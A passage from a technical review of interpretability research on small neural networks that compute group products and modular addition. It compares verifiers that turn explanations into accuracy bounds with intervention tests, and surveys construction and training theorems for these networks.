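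### The ρ-set verifier

The explanation that goes into the verifier lists, for each neuron, its irrep, its ρ-set, its vectors and its strength. The verifier first checks that this explanation describes a bi-equivariant network (steps 1 and 2 below) and then bounds the accuracy in the way described earlier:

1. It multiplies every vector of each supposed ρ-set by every matrix of the irrep and checks that the result is again in the set.
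2. It checks that a is the same for all neurons of a circuit and that the strengths are balanced across the pairs. The sign circuit has a similar check of its own.
3. It builds the idealised network from the listed vectors and runs it once to get the margin.
4. It bounds the distance between the scores of the trained and idealised networks separately for each of the 14,400 pairs.
5. It returns the share of pairs whose distance is smaller than the margin.

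The first two checks justify the single run in step 3. They apply only to the explanation, which can satisfy them exactly even though the trained weights never do. The distance accounts for any mismatch between the explanation and the trained weights. It has three parts: the effect of errors in the output weights, the effect of errors in the hidden layer's outputs, and the largest error in the bias. The verifier bounds the first two parts with the product of lengths described earlier.

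Step 4 still goes through every input pair, though not every candidate. Wu and colleagues also prove a looser version of the distance bound that treats the left and right inputs separately, so it does not need to go through the pairs. The computation it requires grows only as m|G|, but they report no results for this version.

### The coset verifier

To test the older explanation fairly, Wu and colleagues wrote a second verifier, which receives the subgroup and coset for each neuron. It builds its idealised network by averaging the input weights over each coset. It also gives the output weights a single value for all candidates outside the neuron's coset and at most that value for candidates inside it.

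The explanation does not specify how active the neurons are when the product lies outside their coset, so the verifier has to use a worst-case value. For each coset, it finds the lowest activation of the coset's neurons over these inputs and uses that value for all of them. This can leave out almost all of the neurons' actual activity. In the 25-neuron circuit above, for example, only one neuron tests whether 1 goes to 5, and it is inactive for half of the combinations in which the product sends 1 elsewhere. Its guaranteed activation is therefore zero, and the same is true of every other neuron. The circuit still works because every wrong candidate is penalized for at least one object. To use this fact in a proof, a researcher has to know how the activations of different neurons are related, which the coset explanation doesn't specify.

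In the trained networks, the margins from this verifier were above zero, but the distances were much larger, and the bound was 0% in every experiment. The bias was one possible cause, since it is large in practice and the coset account leaves it out. Wu and colleagues therefore trained more networks without a bias, but the bound for those was also 0%.

### Results on 100 networks

Each of the 100 networks had 128 hidden neurons and trained on a sample 40% the size of the full table. All of them learned the task almost perfectly.

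| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set verifier, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set verifier, the 55 that fit the account | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Coset verifier | 0% | not given |

Hardly any network has a bound near the 50.4% average, because the bounds cluster near 100% and at 0%. If 55 networks have a mean bound of 91.7%, they account for the whole average, so the other 45 must have contributed almost nothing. Of the 55, 45 reached at least 95%, which leaves about ten in between, with an average between 54% and 77%. In these ten, the structure is apparently right, but the weights deviate too far from it on some inputs.

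The 91.7% figure shows how tight the bounds are when the explanation holds, not how strong the guarantee typically is. Wu and colleagues decided by inspection which networks fit the explanation, using much the same conditions that the verifier relies on. Barely more than half of the networks fit.

Replacing the weights of the 55 networks with their idealised values lowered the loss in every case. This further supports the explanation and suggests that the parts it leaves out are harmful noise in these networks, much as Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition.

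For S5, the verifier was measured to be about 3 times faster than brute force, far less than the factor of 120 suggested by the growth rates given earlier. This is probably because growth rates leave out constant factors. The verifier performs several separate calculations, while brute force repeats a single simple one that ordinary numerical software handles very efficiently. Wu and colleagues do not break down the times, so their results cannot confirm this explanation. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, but S5 is the largest group for which they report results.

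Even so, the ρ-set verifier's average bound, with failures included, is higher than a verifier could achieve without any understanding of the network. In a third of the time, such a verifier could check about a third of the inputs and guarantee about 34% accuracy.

The 0.75 seconds do not include the time taken to find the explanation. An automated procedure labels the neurons, and its most fragile step is the clustering that recovers the ρ-sets. Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. Because the verifier is sound, choosing the best of several attempts can only tighten the bound, whereas the same selection would bias a statistical test.

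### Two ways in which networks failed to fit

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two kinds of departure from the explanation, each of which violates a condition of the change of variables.

In some networks, the vector a differs between neurons of the same circuit. In the example, each neuron would use its own list of heights. The penalties for a wrong candidate then depend on which neurons compare which objects. This changes with the inputs, so one run no longer gives the margin for every input. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training got stuck in a poor solution, since theoretical work by others suggests that the best solutions have the same margin on every input. The networks still had some regularity, because their different a vectors all lay in a single plane.

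In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron. Suppose the neuron for (b₁, b₅) is missing in the example. Whenever x sends 1 to a higher object than the one y sends to 5, at least one wrong candidate loses its only penalty and ties with the right answer. This happens on 10 of every 25 inputs. A sign circuit breaks the tie if all such candidates have the wrong parity, but that is true for only 4 of those 10 inputs.

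Yet the trained networks with missing pairs are almost perfectly accurate, so something must compensate for the gaps. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral, but they did not turn this idea into a bound. All 100 networks had passed the tests for irreps and cosets, so the researchers learned that their understanding of these networks was incomplete only when they tried to prove accuracy bounds.

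### Other groups and other measures

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller groups: S4, the permutations of four objects, and A5, the even permutations of five. They again trained 100 networks on each group and obtained some useful bounds for both.

| Group | Elements | Input pairs | Hidden neurons | Networks that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | 128 | 45% |
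| S4 | 24 | 576 | 64 | 48% |
| A5 | 60 | 3,600 | 256 | 78% |

Missing pairs were much more common in S4 and A5 than in S5. Wu and colleagues observe that this failure tends to affect groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. That can't be the whole explanation, since by that measure S4, with four vectors for 24 elements, should do worse than A5, with five for 60. They had given the A5 networks more neurons and weaker weight decay, hoping to reduce the number of missing pairs, but this made no significant difference. The findings about individual neurons, such as the rank-one tables, held in every group with real irreps that they examined. The account of what one neuron does therefore seems much more general than the account of how the neurons work together.

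The method also failed to give useful bounds on the loss, which measures how confident the network is in the right answer. Any margin larger than the distance guarantees a correct answer, but an excess of 1 guarantees only that the loss is at most 3.80, compared with 4.79 for guessing blindly among 120 answers. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would require an excess of more than 9. Wu and colleagues also tried calculating the idealised network's loss exactly and adding an allowance for the distance, but the result was no better. They regard both attempts as crude adaptations of a method designed for accuracy.

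Finally, the proof covers only groups whose irreps can all be written with real numbers without doubling their size. This is true of S4, S5 and A5 but not of most cyclic groups. Wu and colleagues found coefficient tables of rank two for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic irreps, instead of rank one. They suspect that networks with complex irreps run the same circuit in complex numbers and keep the real part. The theorem of He and colleagues is consistent with this, since it gives rank-one tables over the complex numbers for every finite group, but it does not bound the accuracy of a trained ReLU network.

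Modular addition shows why the extension may not be straightforward. If p is prime, the cyclic group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself, so the smallest ρ-set for any frequency consists of all p points on the circle. A full circuit for p = 59 would need 59² = 3,481 neurons for a single frequency, while Yip and colleagues' networks had 512 for all frequencies combined. Those networks avoid the double sum by spreading their phases around the circle and approximating one integral. As a result, they are not exactly bi-equivariant, and the strength of the scores at each frequency still depends on a − b.

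## What a bound, a failed bound and a passed intervention each show

Wu and colleagues used addition modulo a prime to check the evidence for cosets. The group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. Each coset of the identity contains a single number, so every function is constant on it, and only a function that ignores its input is constant on the whole group. A network that adds modulo 53 therefore cannot be running the coset algorithm. If it responds to Stander and colleagues' interventions as the S5 networks did, those responses are not evidence of cosets.

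### The same interventions without cosets

Wu and colleagues trained 128 networks on addition modulo 53 and made the same kinds of changes to them that Stander and colleagues had made to their 128 S5 networks. The table gives mean accuracy, with mean loss in brackets.

| Change | Addition modulo 53 | Products in S5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% (0.0711) | 99.99% (2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 3.85% (4.15) | 1% (4.76) |
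| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 99.69% (0.0663) | 100% (2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0.00% (17.2) | 0% (22.4) |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% (0.0045) | 100% (4 × 10⁻¹³) |

The modulo-53 networks start with a higher loss because they trained for fewer steps. Otherwise the two columns show the same pattern, and each result can be explained without cosets.

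The exchange is the most surprising intervention, because the network fails even though a + b equals b + a. Each input passes through two weight matrices in succession, and the exchange swaps only the first, so each second matrix receives numbers from a first matrix it never trained with. This makes the network fail whatever algorithm it runs.

The other results depend on Yip and colleagues' split of the ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half. The linear half integrates to zero at the main frequency in modular addition, and it also cancels in the ρ-set circuit for S5. There, a neuron's input is aᵀc − aᵀc′ and its output weight is proportional to cᵀρ(g)c′, where g = x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹. The term aᵀc does not depend on c′, so summing its contribution over c′ gives a factor equal to the sum of the set's vectors, which is zero. The term aᵀc′ cancels in the same way when we sum over c.

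Replacing ReLU with the absolute value thus removes a half that contributed nothing and doubles the half that did the work. All the leads double, and when the right answer is comfortably ahead, doubling its lead roughly squares the loss. The square of 0.0711 is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. (Doubling alone cannot change which candidate comes first, so the small rise in accuracy must have another cause, probably a linear half that did not cancel exactly.)

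Reversing both signs leaves the absolute value unchanged. Reversing one sign in modular addition shifts that input's wave by half a turn, which negates cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer then gets the lowest score instead of the highest, so accuracy falls to zero rather than to the 1.9% expected from guessing.

The interventions can't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones or from waves spread around a circle. A defender of cosets could object that addition modulo 53 is not a clean control, because the "approximate cosets" that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes for such networks might respond to the interventions in the same way. But Stander and colleagues' claim was about exact cosets, so this objection doesn't support it.

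The interventions were still worth doing. If taking the absolute value had ruined the S5 networks' performance, that would have been strong evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. They add that interventions do not measure how simple an explanation is. A complete copy of the weights would correctly predict the effect of every intervention, but it would be too complex to count as an explanation.

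### From a tight bound to an explanation

Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound from a fast verifier as strong evidence for an explanation. Some steps in their argument are more secure than others.

It begins with soundness, which rules out a false guarantee but supports no explanation on its own, since brute force is sound too.

For 45 networks, checking inputs one by one, without any understanding of the network, would have covered only about a third of them in the time the ρ-set verifier took. The verifier guaranteed results for far more inputs than that, so it must have inferred most of the results.

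The verifier's inference depends on a regularity in the weights, because the verifier can use its single margin only for pairs on which the trained network stays close to a bi-equivariant one. A bound of 95% therefore establishes that the trained network is this close on at least 95% of the pairs.

The remaining step, from the regularity to the explanation, is the weakest. A bound supports only the parts of an explanation that the verifier uses. For example, it does not support any claim about why training arrives at small ρ-sets. The same bound fits more than one description. Wu and colleagues point out that a ρ-set circuit multiplies the entries of ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹) by a fixed table of numbers and adds up the results. One can therefore describe the circuit as a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from the irrep's other matrices, without mentioning pairs of vectors. These descriptions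 are mathematically equivalent, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

A real rival would have to be a different idealised network that also gave a tight bound. The verifier allows fewer rivals than a comparison of scores would, because it measures the distance between the idealised and trained networks neuron by neuron. An idealised network that produced the right scores from very different hidden activity would be far from the trained network on this measure, so its bound would be poor.

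### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

The argument assumes that a verifier can't save much computation without insight into the network. Gross and colleagues used a measure called unexplained dimension to test this on their networks that find the largest of four numbers. Unexplained dimension is the number of values one would still have to read off the network if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true.

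To calculate it, they separate the computations that a proof treats as black boxes from those whose structure the proof uses. A black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers counts as 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions, and the proof's total is the sum over its black boxes. Brute force treats the whole network as one black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, dimensions.

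| Strategy | Unexplained dimension | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified account of attention | 2¹² | 2²² |

The first three rows fit the assumption, and Gross and colleagues describe the overall relationship as a "suggestive correlation". The last row does not fit, since it leaves about half as much unexplained as the row above and takes about twice as many operations. (They round both quantities to the nearest power of two, so the real differences may be smaller.)

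The correlation is also partly true by construction, because a larger black box counts as more unexplained dimensions and takes more work to tabulate. Some insights also leave the measure unchanged. Taking the worst case over better-chosen quantities doubled the sub-cubic bound but, at the precision reported, changed neither the unexplained dimension nor the number of operations.

Most of the fall in unexplained dimension comes from algebra that would work on any transformer of this design, trained or not. The cubic strategy uses it to tabulate the network's separate paths in three tables of 64 × 64 and two of 64 × 4, which hold 12,800 numbers in all, or about 2¹⁴. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, the unexplained dimension of brute force rises to 2¹²⁶, while that of the cubic strategy stays at about 2¹⁴. The measure thus counts knowledge of the architecture as understanding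 of the network. The researchers' findings about attention and copying account only for the much smaller fall from 2¹⁴ to 2¹³ or 2¹².

A checker can save a lot of time without any insight into what a network has learned. Growth rates can also fall without such insight. Wu and colleagues say that brute force grows as m|G|³, but they assume the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices. Faster methods exist and would reduce that growth rate for any weights.

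The fair comparison is therefore with the best proof that uses no knowledge of the particular network. Nobody knows what that proof is, but the S5 experiments provide a partial substitute. The ρ-set verifier ran the same algebra on all 100 networks, but only networks that fitted the explanation got high bounds. The coset verifier used the same formula for the distance and gave no high bounds, so the algebra alone evidently did not produce them.

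Comparing bounds across proofs of different lengths can also mislead. Gross and colleagues found that, within a class of proofs, more faithful explanations were associated with tighter bounds. Across all classes, however, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, because a shorter proof compresses the network more and usually loses some information. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. A bound of 70% from a very short proof can therefore reflect more understanding than a bound of 95% from a longer one.

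### Choosing the best of several explanations

Wu and colleagues could safely keep the best of several candidate explanations for each network because their verifier is sound. By contrast, 20 independent statistical tests of false claims, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

The selection still matters in two ways. If the verifier's code has a bug that sometimes inflates the bound, choosing the highest bound favours runs where the bug occurred. And because the search is not counted in the compute the proof requires, a large automated search could find an explanation that gives a tight bound but that no person can follow. The bound would then show that the weights have a usable regularity, but not that anyone understands it.

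### When the bound is poor

A researcher has to translate an informal explanation into a verifier, and a poor translation can give a poor bound for a good explanation. For example, in one family of sub-cubic strategies, Gross and colleagues replace the last number's direct effect on the scores with a simpler pattern, then limit the error that the remainder could cause. When they did this using a general measure of the remainder's size, the average guarantee was 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. When they instead used the largest difference the remainder could make between two candidates' scores, the guarantee rose to 63.3%. The two versions make the same claim about the network and need about the same amount of computation.

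The coset verifier may have had a similar problem, partly because of its worst-case activations and partly because of how it pools results. For each answer z, it takes the largest distance among the 120 input pairs whose product is z, so a single bad pair makes it reject the other 119 as well. The ρ-set verifier checks each pair separately. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong, because no formal rule governs the translation.

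They also prove that a network with exact coset structure answers every input correctly if it meets three further conditions. Its bias must be zero. Each neuron must give the same output weight to all candidates outside its coset and lower weights to those inside. The cosets whose neurons are guaranteed to respond must together single out every element. The trained networks do not meet these conditions closely, so the 0% bound is compatible with a coset account that is true but leaves out what a proof needs.

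The ρ-set verifier's failures were more informative than the coset verifier's, since they led Wu and colleagues to the networks with varying *a* vectors or missing pairs. The ρ-set verifier had already given bounds near 100% for dozens of networks with the same architecture and training, so the translation was known to work. When it failed on another such network, the most likely cause was the network itself. The coset verifier never succeeded, so its failures could have come from the explanation, the translation or both. Even for the ρ-set verifier, the failed bounds only identified which networks to inspect, and the evidence of a gap came from inspecting their weights afterwards.

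### Average damage and worst damage

Interventions and proofs err in opposite directions because they treat the unexplained parts of a network differently. Before compact proofs, the best-known attempt at a stricter test was causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in a 2022 forum post. Gross and colleagues cite it as one of the methods that test an explanation by ablating what it leaves out. Their own proofs use pessimal ablation, the worst-case version of such a test.

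An explanation can pass an ordinary ablation because the replacements happened to be harmless, or because a rival explanation predicts the same result. A proof that succeeds with the worst replacement rules out the first possibility. But the worst replacement may never occur in the network, so the proof can fail even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the two methods complementary.

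### Several explanations for one network

Even a flawless intervention test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1".

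Researchers tried both of the usual ways to explain a network that computes XOR. They first looked for circuits within the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for logical steps that match the neurons' activity. They found many perfect circuits, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. Both algorithms matched the same network perfectly, each in several places. These explanations disagree about what the network computes internally, and the standard criteria don't determine which one is correct.

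The disagreement over S5 looks similar but ended differently, because irreps and cosets turned out to be partial descriptions of one structure. A compact proof might help with real conflicts, since it has to account for the whole network. If a network contains two separate circuits that each suffice for the right answer, an ablation study can support either one as the explanation. A proof that describes only one must assume the worst case for the other, and its bound will probably be too weak to be useful. XOR can't show whether this works in general, because it has only four possible inputs and checking them all is already about as short as a proof can be. The criteria that Méloux and colleagues tested do not include proof length, so it is an open question how many of the rival explanations would yield a short proof on a larger task.

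*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such redundancy overdetermination and treats it as a central problem for causal methods. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reports similar results for interpretability methods applied to networks with random weights. It recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty, and testing them against networks known to lack the proposed mechanism.

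The networks that add modulo 53 are a test of this kind, and a harder one than networks with random weights. A random network gets almost every input wrong, so it could not have kept near-perfect accuracy after both signs were reversed. Only a network that solved its task without cosets could show that the interventions do not detect them.

A sound verifier can't certify high accuracy for a random S5 network, because such a network is right on only about one pair in 120. A harder test is a network that performs well through a mechanism other than ρ-sets. The 45 networks that did not fit the ρ-set account come close to this test, although Wu and colleagues identified them by much the same conditions that the verifier checks.

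Only some of the S5 results need error bars. The guarantee for a single network doesn't, because it covers all 14,400 pairs. The finding that 45 of 100 networks reached 95% does, because those networks are a sample. If they are independent draws, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. Wu and colleagues used the same training set for all 100 networks, so this range doesn't account for how the results would vary with different training pairs.

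## Certificates for trained weights and theorems about ideal networks

Three kinds of theorem about these networks are easy to confuse. A certificate, such as one of Wu and colleagues' 95% guarantees, is a proof about one set of trained weights. A construction theorem proves that some weights solve the task, usually by writing them down. A training theorem proves that training from random starting weights, under stated conditions, leads to weights of a certain form.

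| Result | What it covers | What it leaves open about a network in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Every input, for one set of trained weights | Why training produced these weights, and whether another run would do as well |
| Construction theorem | Every input, for weights that someone chose | Whether the network's weights resemble the chosen ones |
| Training theorem | Almost every random start, for an idealised form of training | How far the network is from the predicted form, and often whether that form gives right answers |

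The soundness proof behind a certificate does hold for all weights, but the figure of 95% comes from running the verifier on one network.

### Weights written down by hand

The first construction for modular addition came from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. His network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For a neuron with frequency k, write w = 2πk/p as before and choose two random phases φ and ψ. The neuron's contribution to the score of candidate c is

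(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))² · cos(wc + φ + ψ).

Multiplying this out gives ½ · cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's cosine, plus several other waves. The phases cancel in the clock's cosine because the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Every other wave still contains φ or ψ, so these waves largely cancel across many neurons with random phases. Summed over N neurons, the clock's cosine grows in proportion to N, while the other waves grow only in proportion to about √N.

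Gromov labels this argument "Reasoning". It is approximate at any finite width and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, so *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the result as holding in the limit of infinite width. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one, along with a formula for sums of many terms.

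For ReLU networks, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, by Anand Swaroop, proves that the accuracy of such constructions almost surely becomes perfect as the width goes to infinity. The theorem does not give the width needed for a particular accuracy. Swaroop measured that by building networks for addition modulo 97, with 40 random draws of the phases at each width:

| Neurons | Cosines, squaring | Cosines, ReLU | Square-wave inputs, ReLU |
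|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

With 128 neurons, the cosine construction with ReLU gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Trained networks of the same width can do better, because training adjusts the phases so that the leftover waves cancel more completely than they would with random phases. Gromov observed this in his own networks. So a construction's accuracy at a given width is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a trained network's accuracy.

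In another experiment, Swaroop trained networks on tables in which he had replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones. They answered only 0.40% of the held-out pairs correctly. He then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases, and replaced its input weights with square waves and its output weights with cosines. The rebuilt networks answered 95.8% of the held-out pairs correctly. He concludes that the trained networks had encoded much of the algorithm while memorising, which may well be true. But it would be a mistake to treat the accuracy of an idealised network as a guarantee for the trained one. A verifier avoids this by measuring the distance between the two.

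Even an exact construction can be fragile. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two neurons are enough for modular addition if they apply a sine instead of a ReLU and have a constant term. One neuron can compute the sine of w times the sum and the other the cosine, and the output weights can combine them into the clock's cosine. With p = 59 and one frequency, this network is right on every input, but its margin is only about 0.006, so small errors in the weights could make some of its answers wrong.

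Huang and Li also prove that a ReLU network with no constant terms, trained or not, can't answer every sum correctly if its input is only a count of how often each number occurs in the sum. For example, the input for 1 + 1 + 1 is 1.5 times the input for 1 + 1. Multiplying the input by 1.5 multiplies all the network's scores by 1.5, so it gives the same answer to both sums and gets at least one wrong. An impossibility theorem like this one covers all weights, so it applies directly to any particular trained network of the same design.

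Statistical guarantees also apply to trained weights, but they depend on how the training data was sampled. For a network with d neurons trained on n random examples modulo p, Huang and Li prove that, with high probability, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most about √(dp/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network with 512 neurons trained on 80% of the table modulo 59 (n ≈ 2,785), the formula gives about 3.3, or 330%, which is vacuous unless the omitted constant is small. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) derives a bound that depends on the margin the network achieves on its training pairs. Neither bound requires knowing how the network computes its answers.

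### The weights with the largest margin

Construction theorems do not explain why training should find cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, addressed this by studying which weights give the largest margin. Scaling up all the weights raises every margin, so they compared margins at a fixed total weight size. A maximum-margin network has the largest possible value, at that size, for its smallest margin over all input pairs. An earlier theorem links this to training by showing that the weights that minimise the penalised loss come close to the maximum margin when the penalty on large weights is very small.

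For addition modulo a prime p, Morwani and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin network has the following properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.
- All pairs of inputs have the same margin.

The theorem assumes a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input, trained on the full addition table. It also assumes that weight size is measured by summing the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares.

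The proof starts from the average lead of the right answer over the wrong ones. For squaring neurons, this average is a sum of contributions from each neuron. Each contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one from each input function and one from the output function. This sum is larger when a neuron concentrates its weight on one frequency. If all the weight is on one frequency, with amplitude 1 in each function, the product is 1. If the weight is split equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 1/√2, each product to about 0.35, and their sum to about 0.71. Morwani and colleagues then show that single-frequency neurons can be combined so that every input pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie, which makes the average lead equal to the smallest one.

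A "certificate pair" is a network and a distribution over inputs that together prove that no network of the same size has a larger margin. It is unrelated to a certificate for trained weights.

The theorem only partly describes trained networks. In the experiments published with the theorem, squaring networks trained with the cubed penalty came close to the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's weight was on one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the main frequency typically had about 90% of a neuron's weight. The prediction that every frequency appears fits some networks much worse. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, but most of Yip and colleagues' transformers used three to five.

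There is a similar mismatch for S5. Morwani and colleagues extend the theorem to groups, including S5, with real irreps that satisfy a condition on their traces. For S5, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons and predicts that all six non-trivial irreps appear. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128 neurons and never used the six-dimensional irrep. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these networks don't meet its assumptions, but it means nobody can use the theorem to fill in the explanation of a given network.

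### Following the weights during training

A maximum-margin theorem describes the best weights but does not show that training reaches them. For group composition, He and colleagues analyze training itself. Their network also squares its inputs and trains on the whole table. They divide training into two stages. In the first, each neuron's three weight functions change direction but keep a fixed length, and the scores stay close to zero. In the second, the directions stay fixed and only the neurons' strengths grow.

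When all scores are close to zero, the usual loss is nearly a linear function of them. If that linear function replaces the loss, each neuron adds a separate amount to it, so the neurons no longer influence each other. Minimising the loss also becomes the same as maximising the average lead that Morwani and colleagues studied, with matrices in place of amplitudes. Training therefore moves towards neurons with a single irrep and rank-one tables.

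The climb could stall at a point where the slope is zero but the neuron still mixes several irreps. He and colleagues classify all such points and prove that a random start leads to one of them with probability zero. Most of these points still have an uphill direction, and only a vanishingly small set of starting weights avoids drifting that way. Reaching the others requires exact coincidences in the starting weights.

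The theorem concerns the limit of infinite training time under the simplified loss. He et al. also bound how far training under the real loss can depart from training under the simplified one, but the bound grows exponentially with time, so it is useful only for a limited period, which depends on how small the initial scores are.

Having the right form does not guarantee right answers either. For the second stage, He and colleagues prove that the loss falls to zero if an infinitely wide version of the network already ranks the right answer first for every pair. They show that this condition holds for commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, including addition modulo any odd number. For non-commutative groups such as S5, they rely on experiments, mainly with a group of 21 elements.

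In the commutative case, where both inputs share a weight function, they also describe what the infinitely wide network computes. Apart from a constant, the scores are proportional to 2 for the right answer, 1 for 2a and 1 for 2b. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer 2 scores 2, candidates 1 and 3 score 1 each, and 0 and 4 score 0. The extra peaks at 2a and 2b are another form of the pizza factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With squaring in place of ReLU, this factor is squared, and multiplying it by the clock's cosine produces exactly these three terms in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. Gromov's construction has no such peaks because its two input phases are independent.

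The theorem does not predict which irrep a neuron will learn. The average lead has a higher maximum for low-dimensional irreps, which suggests that neurons should learn them more often. In experiments on S4, however, He and colleagues found that higher-dimensional irreps were more common. They attribute this to the random initialization, since an irrep with more matrix entries receives a larger share of the initial weights. For commutative groups, they prove that a neuron learns the irrep with the largest initial share if the phases are already aligned.

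These results rely on squaring as the activation function because it simplifies the mathematics. He and colleagues likewise used mainly ReLU in the experiments and squaring in the theory when they studied modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* allows a wider range of activation functions and derives the sines and cosines from statistics of the training data instead of assuming them. But its expansion around small weights describes only the leading effects early in training, and it requires a function that is smooth at zero, which excludes ReLU.

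### One algorithm for all modular-addition networks?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, makes the broadest claim about these networks. It argues that clocks, pizzas and deeper networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the case of 15 = 3 × 5, the original theorem says that the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. For example, only 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

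A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. Suppose p = 59 and the right answer is 20. The five numbers closest to 20 on each circle, including 20 itself, are:

| Frequency | Numbers closest to 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 |
| 2 | 19, 49, 20, 50, 21 |
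| 3 | 39, 0, 20, 40, 1 |

Only 20 appears in all three rows. Real neurons respond to much wider ranges and with varying strength, so the network adds up graded evidence instead of intersecting sets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough to pick out the right answer. Their model scores each candidate by summing the clock's cosines over m randomly chosen frequencies. For p = 59, their formula shows that with five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and, with at least 90% probability, leads every other candidate by more than 0.5. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.9. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same pattern in trained networks. They also offer a reason for the mismatch with the maximum-margin theorem. Networks with one hidden layer that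 receive each number as a separate symbol learn all the frequencies, but adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number learned to a handful.

The rest of their evidence comes from fitting curves to neurons in networks with one to four layers, over many training settings and with both prime and composite moduli. A single cosine in each input closely fits the neurons in the first layer. In most settings, replacing neurons with their fitted curves preserved accuracy. In transformers with more layers, some neurons in later layers already depend on the sum a + b, so the fit also had to include waves in that sum.

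This is good evidence that all these networks use waves of a few frequencies, but weaker evidence that they share a single algorithm. An approximate coset can be a stretch of almost any length on the circle, so any neuron that applies a ReLU to a cosine will be active on one. The theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets assumes that the neurons compute cosines, which is true in both clocks and pizzas. The researchers also present approximate cosets as uniting cyclic groups with permutation groups, but for permutation groups they rely on the coset neurons that Stander and colleagues reported. They conjecture that this extends to group multiplication in general, but did not test groups between these two extremes.

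McCracken and colleagues support the claim with these fits and replacements, but do not derive an accuracy bound for trained weights from it. Such a bound would need details that the abstract algorithm deliberately omits. The probability in their theorem is also unnecessary for a particular trained network, because a researcher can read off its frequencies and calculate the idealised margin directly. Bounding the distance between the trained weights and the fitted cosines is harder. McCracken and colleagues say they cannot determine how many neurons each frequency needs, and they expect a proof to require careful arguments about ReLU.

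### What a training theorem could contribute to a certificate

A verifier needs an idealised network, that network's margin, and a bound on how far the trained network is from it. A training theorem can help find the idealised network by predicting the form of its weights, which narrows the search for an explanation.

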